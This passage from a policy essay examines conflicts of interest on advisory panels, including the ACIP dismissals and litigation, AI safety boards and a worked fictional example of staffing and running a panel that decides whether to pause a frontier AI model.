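| Any reported conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research support | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Shares, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Stepped out of a vote | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The annual rate of reported conflicts fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. In the last period, fewer than one member at a typical meeting reported a conflict, and most of those conflicts were research funding. The problem Kennedy described was real, but it had mostly disappeared by the time he acted.

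The figures depend on what members declared, and they may overstate the problem because ACIP does not publish formal waivers and some of the reported ties could be past ones. They also don't show whether Kennedy's broader claim about orthodoxy is true. Vaccine experts may well share assumptions that disclosure forms would not reveal, as influenza experts did before 2009. But shared assumptions are a reason to add people with different views, and that reason would also apply to a committee with no financial ties.

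The department's statement identified no conflict for any of the 17 removed ACIP members, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*. In HealthDay's *Ex-Vaccine Panelist Speaks Out on Firing, New Committee*, one of them, Yvonne Maldonado, told reporters that none had an active conflict to report: "At this point, all of us are not working with any of these companies."

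### The replacements and their interests

Kennedy named eight new members two days after the dismissals, including Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician who became the committee's chair. Terhune and Levine (2025) reported for Reuters that Kulldorff had earned thousands of dollars as an expert witness in litigation against Merck over Gardasil, its human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. Another new member had done paid work in a case over Merck's mumps vaccine. Merck won the Gardasil case and a judge dismissed the mumps case, according to BioSpace's *Experts Say Axed ACIP's Conflicts of Interest Are 'a Red Herring'*.

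These payments created a financial interest in whether Merck's vaccines were harmful, though they do not show that the testimony was insincere. IARC's critics had attacked Christopher Portier for the same kind of work. CDC rules bar vaccine advisers from such work while they serve, according to CIDRAP's *RFK announces new ACIP members, including vaccine critics*, but having done it earlier did not disqualify them. Joe Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, told BioSpace that many of the new members also had "intellectual conflicts of interest" because of their established fears about vaccines.

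Before he took office, Kennedy had an interest of his own, a right to referral fees from lawsuits over Gardasil. In January 2025, he told senators that he would transfer that right to one of his sons.

In June 2025 the new committee voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines as routine and left the decision to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to end the 1991 recommendation that all newborns receive a hepatitis B vaccine, and to let parents decide when the mother tests negative. The CDC adopted all three changes. In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

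### The court case and the committee that cannot meet

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, Judge Murphy found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Kennedy had replaced the members without the rigorous screening that ACIP had used for decades. Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees from serving and suspended the committee's three votes and the January schedule.

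The legal ground for blocking the appointments was the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that committees be "fairly balanced", not conflicts of interest. Murphy found that only 6 of the 15 current members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, according to AJMC (2026). The government had argued in *Defendants' Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the new committee was balanced.

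The government appealed only against the block on the 13 members, and in June it asked the court to speed up the appeal. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer said that ACIP could not meet because a judge might block any new appointments too. Appeal judge David Barron said that Murphy's order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. A lawyer for the medical groups replied that the block protected public health. By then, the committee had cancelled two meetings since March and would probably cancel a third (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December.

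Kennedy was also changing other panels. In August he sought members for a second vaccine committee, which had last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). In September he named eight people to the 16-member task force that decides which preventive care insurers must cover in full. The task force had not met for a year, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026).

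The lawsuit undid the committee's votes, but it left the country without a working vaccine committee for most of 2026. Safeguards that apply before members are dismissed would cause much less disruption.

### Five safeguards and their limits

Organisers should write a panel's conflict rules before appointing anyone, publish proposed changes for comment, and apply any change only to later appointments. Scott Pruitt, as EPA administrator, applied his 2017 ban on EPA grant recipients to sitting advisers and did not seek comment first. A comment period would have shown, before any scientist lost a seat, that the rule did not restrict industry consultants.

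ACIP already had written conflict rules, but they were not enough to protect it. Members with a conflict could not discuss or vote on the product concerned, or vote on the manufacturer's other products or directly competing vaccines, according to CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*. Kennedy didn't change these rules. ACIP also needed a rule that members could be removed early only for listed reasons, such as hiding an interest. That would be unfair to a new government if the last one had just filled most of the seats, so terms should end on a fixed schedule. With 17 seats and four-year terms, four or five seats would open each year, and a new government could appoint a majority in a little over two years.

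Rules should apply the same test to money from any source. The EPA could have asked what share of an adviser's income or research budget came from any one body with a stake in the decision, whether the agency, a company or a campaign group. That test might have excluded some grant holders, but it would also have excluded some consultants. At ACIP, fees from people suing a vaccine maker would have counted the same as fees from the maker. Kulldorff would then have had to recuse himself from decisions on Gardasil for as long as the rules treated a past fee as a conflict.

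Anyone who loses a seat over a conflict of interest should receive a letter stating the interest, its size, the decision it could affect and why recusal would not be enough. Under this rule, Kennedy would have had to write 17 letters, and reporters could have checked each one against his department's database. Pruitt would have had to explain why a grant to study one subject disqualified its holder from advising on another.

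An official who does not answer to the appointing politician should decide whether a conflict exists. The politician can still choose among the eligible candidates. In the United States, the Office of Government Ethics could do this job, and the EPA said in 2020 that it would revive its ban only with that office's approval. For ACIP, an independent decision would also have avoided any question about Kennedy's past interest in the Gardasil cases. But such officials need protection from removal, as President Trump removed the head of the ethics office in February 2025.

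Members should have a right of reply, perhaps two weeks to correct the facts, sell shares, give up a contract or offer to sit out certain decisions. The EPA let some scientists choose between their grant and their seat, but gave them no way to argue that the grant was irrelevant. Kennedy announced the ACIP dismissals in a newspaper, and Maldonado responded in interviews after her replacements had started work.

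These safeguards can't stop an elected government from choosing advisers who share its views, and perhaps they shouldn't. Regan replaced his committees without claiming that each member had a conflict. The safeguards would make it harder to present a political choice as an ethical one, so the public could judge it as political.

### Attacks on AI advisers

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety board whose 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Critics objected that the companies would be advising on their own regulation. Alejandro Mayorkas, the department's secretary, said the members understood that the board's mission was not business development.

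Others have objected to money from AI safety donors. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards focusing on remote catastrophes and adopting rules that favoured the leading AI companies. Horizon said that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals.

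In March 2024, *VentureBeat* reported, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the US standards agency, NIST, had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the government's AI Safety Institute. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money into reducing AI risk. Christiano had also led a research team at OpenAI, a more conventional industry tie. The government appointed him the next month.

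Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored a 2024 California bill that would have required safety measures and audits for the largest models. Opponents pointed out that he had a stake in Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems and might gain customers from the bill. Hendrycks gave up the stake and told *TechCrunch* that the billionaire investors who opposed the bill should do the same. He was scoring a point, but his argument was sound, because those investors also had a financial interest in the bill.

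A government could use conflict rules to steer a panel towards its own view of AI risk and describe them as a defence of independence. If it wanted a more relaxed view, it could copy the EPA's directive by barring anyone with a grant from a safety foundation while allowing consultants to AI developers. It could also favour a stricter view by excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer and ignoring salaries paid by campaigns to halt AI development.

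Treating safety foundation funding and developer support differently can be fair, since a contract with a company under review is a closer tie than a grant from one of its investors. But if officials excluded a researcher because of a safety foundation's grant and kept one whose laboratory runs on a developer's donated computing, they would need to explain in writing why the grant was the stronger tie.

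## A worked example: choosing and running an AI risk panel

This section follows a fictional panel that a government has set up to advise on one question, whether to pause the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its day). The panel has 15 members and needs 10 votes to recommend a pause. The minister can reject its advice but must publish the reasons. The panel's first case concerns a model from Tern, a publicly traded developer. Tern and its closest rival, Heron, are also fictional.

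### What a pause could trigger

The organiser should write down what a pause could set off before inviting anyone, because the list shows which ties matter. Here it has four entries:

- *Licences.* The government could stop Tern from offering the model, or require a licence for some users.
- *Contracts.* Tern's customers, including government departments, would lose the model, and some would move to Heron.
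- *Share prices.* Tern's shares would probably fall, along with the value of anything that owns part of Tern.
- *Rules for other developers.* Heron might have to hold back its own next model.

Each of these has a real counterpart in the events of June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

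Anthropic had a lot to lose from a long dispute with the administration. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company relied heavily on federal contracts. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had just filed for a stock market listing that such a dispute could have obstructed.

A pause like this one might bring a rival more customers, but the rival might also face limits on its own models. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). An expert who consults for Heron could therefore gain or lose from a vote against Tern, so the organiser can't infer from the tie which way she will lean.

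Share prices matter more now than they did in June because Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83, and had slipped to about $95 by mid-afternoon. At the peak, the company was worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so a 1% fall would erase more than $20 billion. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14% (Dina, 2026, *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*), so a panel member with Amazon shares also has a small stake in Anthropic.

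Soon almost everyone with a pension may have a financial stake in an AI company. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reported that index funds and American retirement plans could come to hold the company's shares. These stakes are too small to worry about. A panel member with 2% of a $300,000 pension in Tern would hold $6,000 of its shares and lose $600 if the price fell 10%. The panel can exempt diversified funds that the expert doesn't control, as WHO does.

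Panel members will also know the result of a vote before investors do. The panel therefore bars members, staff and specialists from trading shares in any AI developer, or in its large shareholders, from when the secretariat names a model until the government announces its decision.

### Six candidates

All six candidates fill in the same form. With their consent, staff ask Tern and Heron what they have paid or given each person, read the candidates' recent papers and look up their funders. An ethics officer, a post the Fineberg review recommended that WHO create (recommendation 6), then decides what each candidate may do. Anyone with a current financial tie to a developer needs a waiver to vote. The officer has wide discretion over waivers, and both strict and lenient decisions have drawbacks.

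**The engineer** works for Tern and helped to train the model. She declares her salary and $900,000 of Tern shares, half of them unvested. She leaves out a bonus that depends on the launch date, which she had thought of as part of her salary, but Tern mentions it in its reply.

A strict officer refuses her a seat and has her answer questions as an invited specialist. The panel then holds its discussion without her, and members may misread a result that she could have explained quickly. A lenient officer gives her a seat and has her step out of votes on Tern. She could then help with other cases, but many of those would be about Heron, and she would see confidential material about her employer's main rival. The officer decides to invite her as a specialist, which is the easiest of the six decisions.

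**The professor** left Tern 14 months ago and still owns vested shares worth $300,000. She offers to sell them, but staff find that Tern limits how fast former employees may sell after its listing. Real companies have such limits. Dina reported that Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day.

The strict course is to bar her from voting until she has sold everything. Under the European Medicines Agency's three-year rule for former employees, she would also stay out of votes on Tern for another 22 months, and by then much of what she knows about its methods would be out of date. The lenient course is a waiver that lets her vote, but if a pause took 10% off Tern's share price, she would lose $30,000, probably more than the panel would pay her in a year.

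The government knows few people who have trained a model of this size, so the officer grants the waiver. The decision is weak because the professor could have served as a specialist and still told the panel everything she knew.

**The academic with computing credits.** Over the past year, Tern has given his laboratory $40,000 of credits, which is 8% of its $500,000 budget. If the budget were $150,000, the credits would make up 27% of it, and he would be over the panel's 20% limit. Tern's records also show that he had early access to an unreleased model, which he hadn't declared because nobody had put a price on it.

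A strict officer would make him return the unused credits and give up the access before he could vote, and his students could lose a year's experiments. If applied to everyone, this rule would exclude many of the academics who work with the newest models. A waiver would let him keep the credits and the access, but Tern could decline to renew them after a vote it disliked. The government could instead pay for his computing, and $40,000 is very little for a panel whose advice could take a major company's product off the market. This government has no budget for that, so the officer grants a waiver on condition that he accepts nothing more from Tern until a year after the panel has reported.

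**The charity researcher** studies AI risk at a charity that gets 60% of its income from one donor. Staff discover that the donor owns 1% of Tern, which she hadn't known. The charity's reports mostly argue for tighter limits on AI, so its published views conflict with its donor's financial interest.

Applied strictly, the rule bars her from voting, because 60% is far above 20%. But a panel that excluded everyone whose funder owns part of a developer would lose many of the people who have thought hardest about pauses. If she votes, Tern could object to the charity's reports, and Tern's critics could object to the donor's shares.

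The EU has moved between similar positions. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the Commission's draft rules for its scientific panel required experts to have no conflicts of interest, while the final version required only independence from providers of general-purpose models. The researcher might have failed the draft test but would probably pass the final one.

The ethics officer asks whether the donor could punish the panel member for her vote. The donor has already paid its grant through to 2029 and has no say over staff, so the officer gives her a waiver. If the grant had been up for renewal during her term, it would have been better to refuse.

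**The evaluator** runs a firm that Tern has hired to test the model before release. His contract forbids him to disclose the fee, so he declares only that a conflict may exist, as WHO's form allows. Tern tells staff the fee is $250,000.

Treating his firm as part of the industry would keep him from voting on any developer's model. But few independent people have tested a frontier model before its release, so a panel that bars all of them may have no voting member who has done it. A lenient officer would bar him only from votes on Tern. He would then still vote on Heron, which may be his firm's next client, and on whether to require more testing, which would bring his firm business.

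The officer makes him a specialist. He presents his results, and a member who had no part in the tests writes the paragraph on how reliable those results are. If Tern won't let the panel publish his account, the panel can't rely on it.

**The scholar who wants a ban.** Staff find that she has no financial ties. For four years she has argued in print that governments should ban models above a certain level of capability. A strict officer would let her testify but not vote, and would have to treat opponents of pauses the same way. Only people without a published view would then have votes. If the officer gives her a seat, Tern can complain that she made up her mind before seeing any evidence.

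Unlike IARC, this panel has to recommend policy, so the officer asks her to state in writing what finding would lead her to vote against a pause. She replies that she would vote against pausing this model if its reported flaw gave attackers no more help than models already on sale, although she would still want a general ban. This is a good answer because it separates the panel's question from her own campaign. The officer gives her a full seat and puts the equivalent question to a candidate who has signed a letter opposing pauses. A candidate on either side who cannot name such a finding should be a witness rather than a member.

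The government publishes a note on each candidate and allows two weeks for comments.

| Candidate | Published note |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Works for Tern; owns about $900,000 of its shares; has a bonus tied to the launch. Invited specialist. Answers questions on Tern's model, then leaves. |
| Professor | Left Tern 14 months ago; owns about $300,000 of its shares and can't yet sell most of them. Votes under a waiver because few candidates have trained a model of this size. |
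| Academic | Tern gave his laboratory $40,000 of credits (8% of its budget) and early access to one model. Votes under a waiver. Accepts nothing more from Tern until a year after the panel reports. |
| Charity researcher | Her employer gets 60% of its income from a donor who owns 1% of Tern. Votes under a waiver because the donor has already paid the grant and has no say over staff. |
| Evaluator | His firm tests Tern's model under a $250,000 contract. Invited specialist. Presents the tests but does not assess them. |
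| Scholar | No financial ties. Has publicly called for a ban on the most capable models. Full member; her answer on what would change her vote is attached. |

### The vote

The other nine candidates who win full seats have no conflicts of interest, and neither do the two people the government finds to replace the engineer and the evaluator. With the scholar, that makes twelve members without financial ties. The professor, the academic and the charity researcher hold the other three seats under waivers.

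The twelve members without conflicts of interest split 8 to 4 in favour of pausing Tern's model. The next step depends on the other three members.

| What the three members with waivers do | For a pause | Against | Result if a pause needs ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote against | 8 | 7 | Fails |
| Vote for | 11 | 4 | Passes |
| Step out | 8 | 4 | Fails, although two thirds of those voting want a pause |

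The motion passes only if at least two of the three members with ties to Tern support it, so they decide the outcome even though the untied members favour a pause by two to one. They would also decide it if the untied members had split 7 to 5 or 9 to 3. The waivers make no difference if ten or more untied members want a pause, or if six or fewer do.

Recusal doesn't solve the problem, because it has the same effect here as a vote against the motion, and may on the EU's panel too. If five members recuse themselves, the remaining ten must be unanimous, and if six do, no pause is possible. A developer that wanted to avoid a pause would therefore benefit from having ties to as many members as possible, even if they all recused themselves as they should.

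The organiser therefore has to fix the denominator (the number of members that votes are measured against) before anyone knows how a vote will go. If the rule were two thirds of those voting, 8 of 12 would be enough and Tern's model would be paused. But that rule lets a very small group act for the whole panel. With nine members out, four members could recommend a pause.

A better rule would require the votes of two thirds of the members who haven't stepped out, and at least 8 votes, a majority of the full 15. With three members out, a pause would need 8 of 12 votes, and with five out it would need 8 of 10. An abstention should count as a vote against, so that nobody can lower the threshold by declining to vote.

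The organiser could also keep a list of untied alternates to fill the empty seats, so that a pause still takes ten votes out of 15. Suppose each of three alternates independently has a two in three chance of favouring a pause, the same as the untied members had. At least two of them would then vote for it 20 times in 27, or about 74% of the time. Real members persuade each other, so the figure is only a rough guide. The organiser must also fix the order in which alternates are called, or whoever picks them could choose people likely to vote a particular way.

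The wording of the motion matters just as much. If eight members favor a pause, the release goes ahead when a pause needs ten votes, but the model stays off the market when a release needs ten. The law that creates the panel should specify which motion members vote on. A reasonable compromise would be to let eight members recommend a pause of up to two weeks and to require ten votes for anything longer.

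Whatever conflict-of-interest rule it adopts, the panel should publish the votes of members without ties separately from those of members with waivers, because FDA advisers with ties only to the company under review were somewhat more likely to vote for its product. If members without ties vote 8 to 4 and members with waivers vote 0 to 3, a minister who sees only the total of 8 to 7 would miss that difference.

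### An emergency timetable

The panel may have only a day to give its advice. In June 2026, about 24 hours passed between a warning to the US government and the shutdown of an Anthropic model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to say its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies had called by Friday morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

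A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down. Fortune (2026) reported the same deadline, also citing a source close to Anthropic. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

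Just Security pointed out that the government did not publicise the order, its reasons or its legal basis, so outsiders had little way to judge the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said that a letter of this kind needs no review by other departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

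The two sides disagreed about the evidence. Anthropic said that evening that other public models could find the same software flaws, and later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single attack in Amazon's report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its test results, but checking whether other models can do the same is still the right test for a panel to order first. Anthropic's statement suggests that a basic version takes only hours.

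Amazon's role shows why the panel should also ask about the interests of anyone who raises an alarm. Amazon owns a large share of Anthropic and is its main cloud provider, so a shutdown could have cost it money, but it could also have benefited because it develops its own AI models. Nothing reported suggests that it acted for gain, and its stake gave it a reason to keep quiet. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask it about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

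Staff could not properly check 15 declarations in an afternoon, so the fictional government checks them in advance. It keeps a public roster of the 15 members and ten untied alternates. For each of eight developers, the ethics officer records whether each person can vote, can speak as a specialist, or is excluded. Staff review these 200 decisions every six months. The EU appoints its AI experts for renewable two-year terms, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, and that is too long to rely on a single declaration. In an emergency, staff then need to ask only what has changed since the last review.

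| Time after the warning | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | An official records who sent the warning and asks the sender to declare its ties to the developer and its rivals. |
| 1 hour | The secretariat names the developer to everyone on the roster. The trading ban starts. Members report any new tie within the hour. |
| 2 hours | The ethics officer confirms who can vote and calls alternates in their fixed order. |
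| 3 hours | The panel, the developer and the government's testers receive the same evidence. |
| 3 to 14 hours | Testers try to reproduce the finding on the model and on weaker models already on sale. |
| 14 hours | The sender, the developer and any specialists answer questions, then leave. |
| 16 hours | Each member writes down an estimate of the risk before the discussion starts. |
| 19 hours | Members vote by name. |
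| 20 hours | The minister receives the advice, with the count, the recusals and the reasons of both sides. |
| 24 hours | The minister decides and publishes the advice, leaving out details that would help an attacker. |
| 7 days | The pause ends unless the panel votes to renew it. |

If Amazon's call had come at 9 p.m. on the Thursday, the panel would have delivered its advice under this timetable at 5 p.m. on the Friday, about 20 minutes before Anthropic received the directive. So a panel needn't have been slower than the process the government used, but it would have needed testers on call overnight and members willing to vote at short notice.

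If a threat can't wait even a day, such as an attack already under way on a power grid, the minister should be able to act alone, but the order should lapse after 72 hours unless the panel supports it. Officials chose when to end the June controls, which Tucker and colleagues criticised as executive discretion in place of a statutory process.

When the panel reviews a pause at seven days, it may want to let some users back in before others, which creates new conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press reported that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again by exempting a list of organisations from the licence. A bank on such a list can search its systems for flaws with a tool that its competitors lack. A declaration form about AI companies would miss the interest of a panel member who advises that bank, so staff should check members against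 the list before the panel discusses it.

### A one-page checklist for an outside auditor

An auditor can answer some of these questions from published documents, and needs the panel's files for the rest.

| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the organiser list what the advice could trigger before recruiting? | The charter and the date of the first invitation | No list, or one written afterwards |
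| Does the form name the developers, their large shareholders and their testing firms? | The blank form | It asks only whether the expert has a "conflict" |
| Did staff check what experts declared? | Pick five members and repeat the search | An hour's search turns up an undeclared tie |
| Did someone other than the minister decide each case, with reasons? | The decision notes | The same sentence clears everyone |
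| Does the panel treat money from developers, donors and campaigns alike? | Notes on ties of similar size | Only one side's money leads to exclusion |
| Could a specialist have done the job of a member with a waiver? | The waivers | "Expertise" with no account of who else the organiser asked |
| Did the waivers decide any vote? | Recount each vote without them | The result changes |
| Did the organiser fix the denominator, the motion and the order of alternates before the first vote? | Dated rules of procedure | A change made after a model came up |
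| Did recused members and specialists leave? | Attendance log with times | They stayed for the discussion or edited the draft |
| Did anyone trade shares during a case? | Signed statements from members and staff | Missing statements |
| Was the emergency roster current? | Date of each person's last declaration | Any older than six months |
| Did whoever raised the alarm declare their interests? | The log of the first warning | An unnamed or undeclared source |
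| Has any member since taken a job, fee or grant from a developer? | Declarations filed after service | Nobody has asked |
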